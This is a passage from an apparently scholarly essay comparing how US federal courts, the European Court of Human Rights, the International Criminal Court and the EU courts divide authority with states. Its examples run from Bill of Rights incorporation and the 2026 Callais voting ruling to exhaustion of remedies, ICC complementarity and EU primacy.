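The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 after the Civil War and the abolition of slavery, makes almost everyone born in the country a citizen of both the United States and the state where they live. It forbids states to abridge the "privileges or immunities" of US citizens, to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Jacob Howard, who introduced it in the Senate, said that the privileges or immunities included the rights in the first eight amendments.

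Five years later, the Supreme Court left the privileges or immunities clause with almost no practical effect. Louisiana had given one company a monopoly on slaughterhouses around New Orleans, and local butchers sued. By five votes to four, the justices held in the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) that the clause protects only rights that arise from national citizenship, such as protection on the high seas. Justice Samuel Miller feared that a broader reading would make the court a "perpetual censor" of state laws. Later judges therefore relied on the due process clause, whose wording suggests fair procedure more than free speech or religion.

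### The quarrel between Black and Frankfurter

Incorporation through due process began cautiously. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court assumed that states must respect freedom of speech, but it upheld Benjamin Gitlow's conviction for publishing a revolutionary manifesto. In *Palko v. Connecticut* (1937), it held that states must respect only those rights that are "of the very essence of a scheme of ordered liberty". A jury had given Frank Palko a life sentence, but Connecticut appealed and won a death sentence at a second trial. The court held that this did not violate the standard, and the state executed him.

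The justices divided over this approach in *Adamson v. California* (1947). Admiral Dewey Adamson did not testify at his murder trial, and California let the prosecutor use his silence against him, which federal prosecutors could not do. Adamson lost by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, argued that the Fourteenth Amendment applied the whole Bill of Rights to the states. He thought that letting judges decide which rights are essential would let them enforce their own ideas of decency. Justice Felix Frankfurter replied that due process has its own meaning, and that almost none of the earlier justices had read the amendment as Black did. He added that Black's reading would force old federal procedures on the states, including a jury in any civil dispute over more than twenty dollars.

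Black's rule would have made rights easier to predict, while Frankfurter's would have left states freer to reform their courts. From the 1960s, the Supreme Court incorporated rights one at a time, as Frankfurter's approach allowed, but applied each in full, as Black wanted.

In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the Supreme Court also changed its test for which rights bind the states. Louisiana had denied a jury to Gary Duncan, a Black nineteen-year-old accused of slapping a white boy on the elbow, although the offence carried up to two years in prison. The earlier test asked whether one could imagine a fair legal system without the right, and many countries have fair systems without juries. The court instead asked whether juries are fundamental to the American system, and held that they are.

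This made foreign practice far less relevant than it is in Strasbourg. In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), the city defended its near-total handgun ban partly by pointing to other civilised countries that tightly restrict handguns. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. A right now binds the states if it is fundamental to the American scheme of ordered liberty or has deep roots in the nation's history and tradition.

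Only a few clauses of the Bill of Rights have not been applied to the states. Under Supreme Court decisions from 1884 and 1916, states may prosecute serious crimes without a grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring charges, and may try civil cases without a jury. The Court has never decided whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes, binds the states.

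### One right, two strengths?

A court could incorporate a right but apply it to the states in a weaker form than to the federal government. This approach, which judges call "two-track" or "dual-track" incorporation, is the nearest American counterpart to the margin of appreciation. For nearly fifty years it affected how two states could convict people.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) recounts how Louisiana sent Evangelisto Ramos to prison for life without parole although two of his twelve jurors had voted to acquit. In 48 states and in federal court, one such vote would have prevented a conviction. Louisiana first allowed 10-to-2 verdicts at an 1898 convention whose avowed purpose was white supremacy. The delegates expected the federal courts to strike down an open ban on Black jurors, so they chose a rule that would let white jurors outvote Black ones. Oregon adopted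 its own version in the 1930s, during the Ku Klux Klan's rise in the state.

In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld both states' rules allowing non-unanimous verdicts, even though most justices held each of two views that together would have defeated the states. Five thought the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury in criminal cases, requires unanimity, and eight thought its jury guarantee means the same in state and federal courts. But Justice Lewis Powell thought the amendment requires unanimity only in federal courts, so he voted with the four justices who thought it never does, and the convictions stood.

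*Ramos* ended the practice by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) and on a 1964 ruling that had rejected applying only a "watered-down" version of the Bill of Rights to the states. In *Timbs*, police had seized a $42,000 Land Rover over a heroin offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. All nine justices held that the ban on excessive fines binds states as fully as it binds the federal government. Gorsuch also criticised the four justices of 1972 for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of unanimity. He said they had counted fewer deadlocked juries as a gain without asking whether some deadlocks protect innocent people, and had ignored why the two states wanted non-unanimous verdicts.

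The history is a strong reason to distrust Louisiana's claim to local variation, but it does not refute the two-track idea in general. Powell's better argument was that states should be able to experiment with procedure. Justice John Marshall Harlan had also warned that a single standard could lower protection in federal courts. After *Duncan*, for example, Florida wanted to keep its six-person juries. The Supreme Court allowed them in 1970 by holding that the Constitution does not require twelve jurors, which reduced the federal guarantee to accommodate state practice.

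The dissenters in *McDonald* made a similar case about guns. Justice Stephen Breyer argued that gun violence differs greatly between cities and rural areas, that local legislatures can study it better than judges can, and that a national rule would end useful experiments. Justice John Paul Stevens thought a right could bind the states without having the same content at the state and federal levels. Justice Samuel Alito answered that every incorporated right limits local choices, and that the court had incorporated other rights anyway.

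Alito's reply is correct but incomplete. Breyer's argument could defeat almost any national right, but Alito does not explain why a restriction that is excessive in a quiet county must also be excessive in a city with many shootings. The Strasbourg court could consider that difference when assessing proportionality. American judges have less freedom to do so, because in 2022 the Supreme Court told them to test gun laws against historical practice rather than weigh the right against public safety.

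The dissenters in *Ramos* argued mainly that the court should respect its 1972 precedent, on which two states had relied in thousands of trials. They did not defend local variation.

Part of the American resistance to a two-track rule, under which a right would bind the states less strictly than the federal government, comes from the structure of a federation. American judges apply the same text to both levels of government, so such a rule would openly give a defendant less protection in state court than in federal court. The Strasbourg court supervises states but no European federal government, so there is no stronger federal version of a Convention right to compare with a weaker state one.

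A single standard can still produce different local results. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court let juries judge obscenity partly by the standards of their own community, reasoning that people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas tolerate. This approach resembles the one in *Handyside*, except that the local standards also apply in federal prosecutions.

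### Can Congress raise the floor?

Section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment gives Congress the power to enforce the amendment by "appropriate legislation". The question is whether Congress may give rights more protection than judges think the Constitution requires.

In *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966), the Supreme Court seemed to let Congress override a state law that the Court itself had not found unconstitutional. New York required its voters to be literate in English. Congress overrode the requirement for people who had finished sixth grade in Puerto Rican schools that taught in another language. The justices upheld the federal law because Congress could reasonably think the vote would help Puerto Ricans obtain equal treatment.

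The court set a stricter limit after a dispute about a church. In 1990 it had held that a neutral law can restrict religious conduct without any special justification. Congress disagreed and in 1993 passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which required governments at every level to show a compelling reason for any substantial burden on religion. When Boerne, Texas, refused Archbishop Patrick Flores permission to enlarge a church, he sued under the Act. The Federal Judicial Center's *City of Boerne v. Flores* recounts that an appeals court sided with him because it thought Congress could give more protection than the Constitution requires.

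The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *City of Boerne v. Flores* in 1997. Justice Anthony Kennedy held that Congress can prevent or remedy violations of a right but cannot change what the right is. A law that forbids some constitutional conduct can still count as a remedy, provided there is "congruence and proportionality" between the injury and the means Congress chose. The Act failed because Congress had found few recent examples of laws that targeted religion, yet had restricted every kind of law in the country.

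This test protects states from the national legislature, although its wording resembles that of the European Court of Human Rights. The test is similar to the serious form of proportionality that Davies wanted for the EU.

### A nurse and a courthouse staircase

Two cases under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 show how judges apply the test. In both, the plaintiffs sought damages from a state. States are normally immune from such claims, but Congress can remove the immunity with a valid law under section 5.

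Patricia Garrett, a director of nursing at an Alabama state hospital, lost her position after taking leave for breast cancer treatment. In *Board of Trustees of the University of Alabama v. Garrett* (2001), the majority began by defining the constitutional right. Under the Court's precedents, a state may treat disabled employees differently for any rational reason, including cost. The majority then looked for a record of states breaking that lenient rule and found about half a dozen possible examples, though Justice Breyer's dissent listed hundreds of reports of discrimination. Finally, it compared the remedy with the problem and found that the Americans with Disabilities Act required employers to adapt jobs and workplaces, which the Constitution did not. The Court ruled against Garrett by five votes to four.

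George Lane used a wheelchair and had to answer criminal charges on the second floor of a Tennessee courthouse that had no lift. He crawled up the stairs for his first hearing. At the second he refused to crawl or let officers carry him, and the state jailed him for failing to appear. In *Tennessee v. Lane* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. The right at stake was access to the courts, which judges protect much more strictly than they protect disabled people's jobs. The majority also found ample evidence that states had shut disabled people out of public services. The Americans with Disabilities Act required only reasonable changes, such as moving a hearing to the ground floor.

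The two results are consistent, because Congress has more room to legislate where the underlying right is stronger. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was the only member of both majorities, and Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Lane*, called the test an invitation to judicial arbitrariness. It is especially hard to predict how much evidence Congress needs. *Garrett* had a limited effect, since Alabama still had to obey the Act and could be sued to change its conduct rather than for damages.

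### Voting rights from 1965 to 2026

The Fifteenth Amendment (1870) forbids states to deny the vote because of race and gives Congress a similar power of enforcement. For decades southern states evaded it with poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race. When courts blocked one method, officials switched to another. According to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

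Congress responded with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. States and counties with a record of suppressing votes had to get federal approval before they changed any voting rule, a procedure called preclearance. This put the burden on the state before an election instead of on voters afterwards. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the formula that selected these places. The formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s, and the majority held that Congress needed current reasons to treat some states differently. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that ending preclearance because it had worked was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

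That left Section 2 of the Act, which applies nationwide and lets voters sue. In 1980 the Supreme Court had ruled against plaintiffs who could not prove intentional discrimination. Two years later Congress amended Section 2 to cover rules that result in minority voters having less opportunity to elect candidates of their choice. *Callais* arose after a federal judge found that Louisiana had probably violated Section 2 by drawing only one majority-Black district out of six. The state drew a second, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination.

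On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the new map by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Alito applied *Boerne* to the Fifteenth Amendment. He held that because the amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, Section 2 can impose liability only where the evidence strongly suggests that a state discriminated on purpose. Section 2 therefore had not required the second district and could not justify using race to draw it. Challengers to a map must now offer an alternative that achieves all of the state's lawful aims, including partisan ones.

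Kagan gave an example to show how much this changes. A state has one district that is 90 per cent Black and votes Democratic, and five that are 90 per cent white and vote Republican. The legislature splits the first district among six new ones. If the old districts were equal in size, Black residents now make up an average of about 23 per cent of each new district and cannot elect anyone without white support. The legislature says it wanted six safe Republican seats. No alternative map can contain both a majority-Black district and six safe Republican seats, so the challenge fails.

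Alito answered that race and party preference often overlap, and that without this requirement Democrats could use Section 2 to bring the challenges to partisan maps that federal courts have refused to hear since 2019. That is a real problem, but his solution lets a legislature defeat a claim by announcing a partisan aim, even though Congress amended the law so that voters would not have to prove motive. Congress was also able to reverse the 1980 ruling with an ordinary statute, but a new statute restoring the results test would now face the constitutional objection in *Callais*.

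A month later, Louisiana's legislature approved a map without the second majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). The ruling also affected state elections. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) describes how the ruling undid a victory that would have led to special elections for Mississippi's supreme court under a fairer map.

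In the first elections after the ruling, Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of the six southern states that had redrawn their congressional districts, according to the election lawyer Travis Crum, quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr 2026). Crum credits very high Black turnout. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) reported that a strong Democratic year had held off a feared record drop in Black representation. One election in a good year for Democrats is weak evidence that the districts no longer matter, and states will draw a full set of new maps after the 2030 census.

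### Above the floor

States may give more protection than the federal Constitution requires, and state courts generally have the last word on their own constitutions. In a 1973 case from Texas, the US Supreme Court found no federal right to equal school funding, but in 1989 the Texas Supreme Court held that the state's funding system violated the Texas constitution. Massachusetts judges recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2003, twelve years before the US Supreme Court did.

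As in *Lautsi*, it is harder for a state to go further in protecting one person's rights when another person's rights are also at stake. California's constitution allowed students to collect signatures in a private shopping centre, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court rejected the owner's claim that this violated his property and speech rights. But the court struck down Louisiana's second majority-Black district, holding that it violated other voters' right to equal treatment.

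### Are federal judges better guardians?

The case for a central guarantee assumes that the centre will protect people whom their neighbours mistreat. The Supreme Court's record is mixed. In 1859 it overruled Wisconsin judges who had freed an abolitionist held for helping a man escape from slavery. In 1896 it upheld racial segregation, which it did not reject for schools until *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). In 1905 it struck down a New York law that limited bakers' working hours. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang*, a critique of *Callais*, argues that the court did most for minority voters when it upheld the wider protections Congress passed.

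Madison replied in *Federalist No. 51* that two levels of government give people "double security". Suppose state and federal judges would each stop seven abuses out of ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only nine abuses in a hundred. If they share prejudices and always fail together, both will miss thirty, and the second court adds no protection. Southern state judges and federal judges in the 1890s were probably closer to the second case.

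The calculation also assumes that either court can protect a person without the other's consent. This was true for Ramos, who won in the US Supreme Court after losing in Louisiana, but not for the Wisconsin abolitionist or the New York bakers, because the federal court removed protection that a state had already given them.

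## Taking turns: exhaustion of domestic remedies and the International Criminal Court

The American argument over incorporation is partly about which judges protect people better. Some international courts avoid that question by taking turns with states. National authorities get the first chance to deal with a complaint or a crime, and the international court may act only if they fail. But the European Court of Human Rights and the International Criminal Court each decide when the state's turn is over.

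### What an applicant must try first

Article 35 of the European Convention requires applicants to exhaust domestic remedies, which means trying the remedies available in the national system before applying to the Strasbourg court. This gives the state a chance to correct its mistake first. The rule comes from general international law, and the American and African human rights treaties also contain it.

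Applicants do not have to try every domestic remedy. A guide by the European Court of Human Rights, last updated in February 2026, calls the exhaustion rule "golden rather than cast in stone". A remedy counts only if the applicant can start it without an official's permission, it can repair the harm, and it has a reasonable prospect of success. A complaint to a ministry about its own staff does not normally count, and neither does an appeal against deportation to a country where the applicant risks torture, if the authorities can deport the applicant before it is heard. If several remedies would achieve much the same thing, the applicant only has to try one.

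Within those limits the court is strict. An applicant who merely doubts that a remedy will work must still try it, and so must one who lives abroad. In 2026 the court rejected a complaint by foreign nationals who blamed Ukraine for not closing its airspace before the downing of flight MH17, because they had not used the Ukrainian courts.

The applicant then has four months from the final domestic decision to apply to Strasbourg. Protocol 15, which amended the Convention, shortened this limit from six months and also added subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the preamble. It can be hard to satisfy both the deadline and the exhaustion rule. For example, a prisoner might lose an appeal in January but still be able to ask the supreme court to reopen the case. If that request counts as an effective remedy and she skips it, her complaint fails for non-exhaustion. But if she waits until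 September for an answer and the request does not count, her complaint is too late. The Strasbourg court sometimes excuses people who waited in good faith. It also lets applicants file before the last domestic ruling, as long as that ruling arrives before the court decides whether to admit the case.

A state can give up its right to deal with a complaint first. If the government does not object in its initial observations that domestic remedies were not exhausted, it will usually lose the right to do so later. But the judges enforce the four-month limit whether or not the government mentions it.

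### Who has to prove what

A group of villagers in south-east Turkey said that state security forces burned their homes and drove them out on 10 November 1992. The region was under emergency rule because of the conflict with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. The villagers went to Strasbourg without bringing any case in Turkey. The government replied that Turkish administrative courts regularly compensated victims of the conflict without requiring them to prove fault.

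The European Court of Human Rights' *Akdivar and Others v. Turkey* sets out who must prove what in a dispute over exhaustion. The government must first show that an effective remedy existed in practice as well as on paper. The applicant must then show that she used it, that it was inadequate in her case, or that special circumstances excused her. One such circumstance is that the authorities did nothing about serious allegations against their own agents. The burden then returns to the government, which must show what it did in response.

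In *Akdıvar and Others v. Turkey* (1996), the Turkish government gave the European Court of Human Rights many judgments awarding compensation, but could not produce one for houses that security forces had deliberately burned. Amnesty International told the court that some people who sought compensation for destroyed villages had been tortured or killed, or had disappeared. The judges said they had to take realistic account of the legal and political context and the applicants' circumstances, as well as the remedies that existed in law. They dismissed the government's objection that the applicants had not exhausted domestic remedies, and found violations of the rights to home and property.

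Dividing the burden of proof this way is sensible because the government knows its own legal system and can look up the judgments, whereas a villager whose house has burned down would struggle to prove that no court in the country would help her. A separate exception covers an "administrative practice", where officials repeatedly break the Convention and their superiors tolerate it, because a state cannot insist that people use courts it has made useless.

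### A reservist from Niš

Boban Vučković's case was much less serious, and he followed the usual route much more closely. He was one of thirty army reservists, most from around the Serbian city of Niš, who said the state still owed them daily allowances for their service during the NATO intervention of 1999. In January 2008 the government agreed to pay only some reservists, depending on where they lived.

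According to the European Court of Human Rights, the thirty men sued for the money in the civil courts in March 2009 and mentioned the 2008 agreement as discriminatory. In July 2010 the first court dismissed the claim because they had sued too late, and the appeal court agreed that November, although other Serbian courts had allowed identical claims. The men appealed to the Constitutional Court in January 2011 and, without waiting for its ruling, applied to the Strasbourg court that year. In August 2012 a chamber of the Strasbourg court held that the constitutional appeal was not an effective remedy for this kind of discrimination complaint, so the men had not needed to use it. That December the Constitutional Court ruled in their favour, but only because the civil courts had been inconsistent, and as redress it ordered that the ruling be published in the official gazette.

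The government took the case to the Grand Chamber and won in March 2014, by fourteen votes to three. The majority held that the men had not complained of discrimination to the Constitutional Court, either expressly or in substance. They had mentioned the 2008 agreement in their appeal, but relied on the rights to a fair hearing and to equal protection by the courts rather than on the constitutional ban on discrimination. The Constitutional Court considers only the request before it, so in the majority's view it never had a proper chance to rule on discrimination.

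The three dissenters called this an "excess of formalism". They thought the whole dispute was about unequal treatment, and that the men had done what the rule requires by going all the way to the Constitutional Court. In *Vuckovic and others v. Serbia*, a comment on the judgment, De Vylder asked at the time whether the Strasbourg court was getting stricter.

The dissenters' argument is stronger. The majority looked at three comparable cases in which other reservists had expressly invoked the ban on discrimination, and the Constitutional Court had not decided in any of them whether the 2008 agreement was discriminatory. The majority was right that these cases did not prove that a properly argued complaint was bound to fail, but that is a demanding standard for a man claiming army allowances. Five years after he first sued, Vučković had no binding ruling on whether the agreement had discriminated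 against him because of how his lawyers had framed one appeal.

### Sent back to Cyprus

The court normally judges whether an applicant had exhausted domestic remedies when he applied. It makes an exception when the state later creates a new remedy, often because the court told it to. Thousands of similar complaints can then go back to the national level, including those filed before the remedy existed.

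After Turkey's military operation in northern Cyprus in 1974, many Greek Cypriots lost access to their property there. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights told Turkey to provide a remedy. That December the "Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus", which only Turkey recognises, passed a law setting up an Immovable Property Commission that could return property, exchange it or pay compensation. In *Demopoulos and Others v. Turkey* (2010), the court's Grand Chamber declared eight applications inadmissible because the owners had not gone to this commission, even though all eight were made between 1999 and 2004, before it existed. Strasbourg Observers (2010) reported that the judges had called the remedy accessible and effective despite complaints that the commission was not impartial, since the president of the breakaway north appoints all its members.

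*K.V. Mediterranean Tours Limited v. Türkiye* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, concerns a company that owned a building complex in the fenced-off part of Famagusta. The company filed a claim with the commission in July 2010, after that ruling. The northern authorities had thirty working days to reply but took more than nine years, and the commission granted them ten adjournments in the first two years alone. The company then boycotted the hearings for four years, so it was partly responsible for the delay, but its claim was still pending in June 2025, nearly fifteen years after it filed.

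The judges found that the commission had violated the company's right to property and that the company had been entitled to bring its case to Strasbourg. But they limited this finding to this case and held that other owners must still go to the commission first. They noted that the commission had awarded about £483 million and that some owners had settled their claims satisfactorily. By October 2024 it had finished 1,869 of 7,800 claims. At the average pace since the law took effect, the remaining 5,931 would take about sixty more years.

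A court that receives complaints from 46 countries cannot value thousands of Cypriot houses, so it has a good reason to send those claims back. But delay can defeat a right as thoroughly as refusal, particularly for people who left their homes as adults in 1974. The court treats each long delay as a fault in one case and the remedy as sound in general. That distinction is hard to maintain when three-quarters of the claims are unfinished after almost two decades. The judges told Türkiye to speed up the commission's work and to create a remedy for its delays, which suggests that they also doubt the distinction.

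### Six young people and thirty-three states

Six Portuguese applicants, aged between 11 and 24 according to the Law Gazette, complained that Portugal and 32 other European states were violating their rights by doing too little about climate change. They had not first brought a case in any national court.

The European Court of Human Rights (2024) unanimously rejected the complaint in *Duarte Agostinho*. As for Portugal, the Grand Chamber noted that its constitution gives people a right to a healthy environment that they can enforce directly in court, and that Portuguese law lets anyone sue over the environment without showing a personal stake. The applicants had argued that the Court should rule on climate change before the national courts did. The judges found this "vision of subsidiarity" difficult to accept because theirs is not a court of first instance. They added that, without domestic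 findings, they could not tell how climate change had affected each applicant.

The remedy was untested because no Portuguese court had yet decided a climate case. In an Irish case of 2010, the Strasbourg court had refused to count a constitutional remedy that had existed in theory for almost twenty-five years without anyone using it. It seems to have treated Portugal differently because Portuguese courts were already hearing other environmental cases. On the same day as the Portuguese decision, the court partly upheld a complaint against Switzerland by an association of older women, who had first taken their case through the Swiss courts.

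The claim against the other states failed instead because the applicants lived in Portugal. A state owes Convention duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. The judges accepted that emissions in one country harm people in others who have no vote there, but they feared that if this were enough to establish jurisdiction, any state could owe duties to almost anyone in the world. They saw no gap in protection, since each state answers for its own share of emissions. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) quotes scholars who disagree and warn that the ruling may limit access to justice for those most vulnerable to climate harm.

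Taking turns works only if some lower level is responsible for the person who complains. A teenager in Portugal can sue Portugal and a German can sue Germany, but under this ruling the teenager cannot complain to the Strasbourg court about German emissions, even though they reach her. Oates thought local governments would ignore this kind of spillover, and requiring people to go to national courts first will not fix it.

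### The International Criminal Court's version

Under the International Criminal Court's rule of complementarity, whether the court can hear a case depends on what states have done, and victims do not have to go to a national court first. Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, bars a case if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to investigate or prosecute. It also bars most cases in which a national court has already tried the person for the same conduct.

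The judges first ask whether any state is acting. In 2009 the court's Appeals Chamber rejected a challenge by Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, who argued that Congo was able to try him. The chamber held that if no state is investigating or prosecuting, the case is admissible, and the judges don't need to ask whether the state is willing or able. Otherwise a state with good courts could protect a suspect by doing nothing.

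If a state is acting, the judges check whether it is investigating the same person as the international court for substantially the same conduct, a test they have used since a 2011 ruling on Kenya. The charges can differ, so a national prosecutor may charge murder where the international court charges a crime against humanity. The judges consider whether the state is unwilling or unable to pursue the case only if it passes this test. A state is unwilling if it is shielding the suspect, if it delays in a way that suggests it does not want justice done, or if its proceedings are biased and inconsistent with an intention to bring the suspect to justice. It is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence or otherwise carry out the proceedings.

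### Two Libyan suspects

The court applied these tests to two men accused over the same events and reached opposite results. In February 2011 the UN Security Council referred the situation in Libya to the court, and in June the judges issued warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the ruler's son, and Abdullah al-Senussi, the head of military intelligence. The prosecutor accused both of murder and persecution in the crackdown on protesters. After the regime fell, the new government wanted to try them in Libya.

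In May 2013 the judges ruled that Gaddafi's case was admissible in The Hague. Libya had taken some steps to investigate him, but its evidence did not show clearly enough which conduct the investigation covered. Libya was also unable to carry out the proceedings, because a militia in Zintan was holding Gaddafi and would not hand him over to the government. The government had not managed to find him a lawyer either.

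That October the judges ruled al-Senussi's case inadmissible. The government held him in Tripoli and produced enough witness statements and documents to show that it was investigating the same conduct. He had no lawyer either, but the judges thought Libya could still find him one. The Appeals Chamber upheld both decisions in 2014.

The rulings are consistent, since custody and evidence differed between the two men. Libya did not surrender Gaddafi after losing, and in July 2015 a Tripoli court sentenced both men to death, a penalty the international court cannot impose, in a mass trial that the United Nations later criticised as unfair. Al-Senussi's lawyers had argued that a state that denies a suspect a fair trial should lose its priority to try him. The Appeals Chamber replied that it was not a human rights court, and that unfairness counts only if it is so extreme that the proceedings could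 not provide any genuine form of justice.

This answer follows the text of Article 17, which the drafters aimed mainly at states that protect the guilty. But it means complementarity protects the accused from an overeager state much less than a rights floor does. The Gaddafi ruling also shows that a higher level can be entitled to act but unable to, because the court has no police and depends on states to arrest people.

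### When does a state's turn begin?

Disputes about complementarity can start before there is any suspect. When the prosecutor opens an investigation, Article 18 generally requires the prosecutor to notify the states concerned, which then have one month to report their own investigations and ask the prosecutor to defer to them. Israel was notified of the Palestine investigation in March 2021 and made no such request, because it denies that the court has authority over the matter. It later argued that the war that began in October 2023 was different enough to require a new notice. A majority of the Appeals Chamber rejected this argument in December 2025. Israel can still challenge the admissibility of individual cases, but a state that boycotts the court risks missing its chance to stop an investigation at the start.

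The Philippines and Venezuela asked for deferral in time, but lost on appeal in 2023 and 2024 respectively. The Philippines could point to few concrete steps in its inquiries into killings during its "war on drugs". Venezuela's investigations mainly concerned low-ranking officers, while the prosecutor was examining an alleged policy of attacking opponents. In both situations, the judges let the prosecutor's investigation resume because the state had not shown that its own investigations matched it. Similarly, Turkey in *Akdivar* could not show a judgment that matched the villagers' complaint.

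### How closely must the cases match?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks the judges require too close a match between the national case and the court's own. He argued in 2016 that the court should leave a case to the state whenever the state makes a genuine effort to bring the suspect to justice, whatever conduct it prosecutes. National prosecutors in a country recovering from war have little money and may be able to prove some crimes much more easily than others, so it seems wasteful to make them build the same case as the prosecutor in The Hague.

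Heller's main example is Simone Gbagbo, the former first lady of Côte d'Ivoire, whom the International Criminal Court wanted on charges of crimes against humanity committed after the disputed 2010 election. In March 2015 an Ivorian court sentenced her to twenty years in prison for undermining state security. Two months later the Appeals Chamber held that the international case was still admissible, because the Ivorian authorities had not shown that they were investigating substantially the same conduct. In Heller's view, the twenty-year sentence was enough to show that the state was not protecting her.

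But a crime against the state is different from a crime against the people who died, and families of murdered protesters may reasonably want a court to decide who killed them. An Ivorian court later acquitted Gbagbo of crimes against humanity, and in 2018 the president granted her an amnesty. These decisions do not refute Heller's argument, because his test would let the international court examine whether they were genuine, but they show how much would depend on reading a government's motives.

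The matching test spares the judges much of that work. A government that wants to stage a sham trial will often choose minor charges or junior defendants, and the judges can reject such a case because it doesn't match the ICC's, without calling the government dishonest. A state can still pass the test by charging the right person with the right crime and then losing on purpose, in which case the judges must decide the harder question of whether it was shielding the suspect. Heller is right that honest prosecutions sometimes fail the test. A reasonable compromise would be to give a state more time when it is plainly prosecuting a suspect for something serious, and to require a match only at the end.

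### Does the threat of The Hague prompt trials at home?

Supporters of complementarity hope that states will prosecute crimes themselves to keep the international court out. Guinea is probably their best example. On 28 September 2009 soldiers attacked an opposition rally in a stadium in Conakry, killing more than 150 people and raping many women. The international prosecutor began a preliminary examination within weeks and returned repeatedly to check on progress. Guinea opened a trial on the thirteenth anniversary of the massacre, and in July 2024 its judges convicted the former military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara, of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to twenty years. In March 2025 Guinea's leader pardoned him on health grounds.

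Sudan's response looks more like an attempt to satisfy the test on paper. In June 2005, a day after the prosecutor opened an investigation into Darfur, Sudan announced a special court for crimes there. It tried a handful of mostly minor cases and no senior officials. Sarah Nouwen, who studied Sudan and Uganda in a 2013 book, found that the international court had prompted new laws and institutions in both countries but very few trials for the crimes it was investigating.

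The statistical evidence is more encouraging. In a 2017 article comparing African countries, Geoff Dancy and Florencia Montal found that international investigations were associated with more domestic prosecutions of state agents for human rights abuses. Many of these trials were of lower-ranking officials and had little to do with the international cases. The link may be partly coincidental, since the court investigates countries where abuses are already prominent and lawyers are already pressing for trials. But it fits what happened in Guinea, where victims' groups had been demanding a trial for years and the prosecutor's visits helped them press a reluctant government.

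## No agreed final judge: the German constitutional court and the EU Court of Justice

The international courts in Strasbourg and The Hague decide for themselves when they can intervene in a matter first left to a state. In the European Union, courts at two levels each claim similar authority. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg holds that it alone can decide where the Union's powers end. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, holds that it can stop an EU act from applying in Germany if the act goes beyond the powers Germany transferred. The two courts dispute what German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide the limits of one's own powers or those of another level of government.

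### An electricity bill and an export deposit

Italy nationalised its electricity industry in 1962. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the companies, used a dispute over an electricity invoice to argue before a Milan magistrate that the nationalisation broke the treaty of the European Economic Community, the Union's forerunner. The magistrate asked the Court of Justice to interpret the treaty, a procedure known as a preliminary reference. The Italian government called the request "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge only had to apply Italian law.

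The treaty had no clause on whether Community or national law prevailed. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the European Court of Justice reasoned that the member states had limited their own sovereignty and created a separate legal system, which each accepted on condition that the others did too. A state therefore could not give precedence to its own later laws. Community law prevailed over domestic provisions, "however framed", a rule now known as primacy.

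Six years later the Court of Justice applied primacy to national constitutions. A German firm had used only part of its licence to export 20,000 tonnes of corn semolina, and it complained that forfeiting a deposit of about 17,000 marks as a result violated its fundamental rights. According to the extract in Europa-Universität Viadrina's *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft*, the judges held that only Community law could determine whether a Community measure was valid, because national standards would make the law differ from state to state. They said they protected fundamental rights themselves, as general principles of Community law, and found no violation.

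The worry about uniformity is reasonable. If each of today's 27 member states independently refused to apply 1% of EU laws, only about 76% of EU laws would apply in every member state.

The German judges instead start from the premise that EU law applies in Germany because the German parliament ordered its application in the statute approving the treaties. Parliament could give that order only within the limits of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, so EU law can have no effect in Germany beyond those limits. The judges also reject the claim in *Costa* that exceptions would call the whole Community into question. German courts sometimes refuse to apply a foreign law that offends basic German principles, and nobody thinks this threatens the foreign legal system.

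Each court's argument is consistent if one accepts its premise. The EU treaties created the Court of Justice, so it cannot let 27 national constitutions decide whether EU law is valid. The German court cannot enforce what the Basic Law forbids, because its own authority comes from the Basic Law. No institution has authority over both courts to settle the dispute, as the Swiss parliament did in the Cadro case.

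### "As long as"

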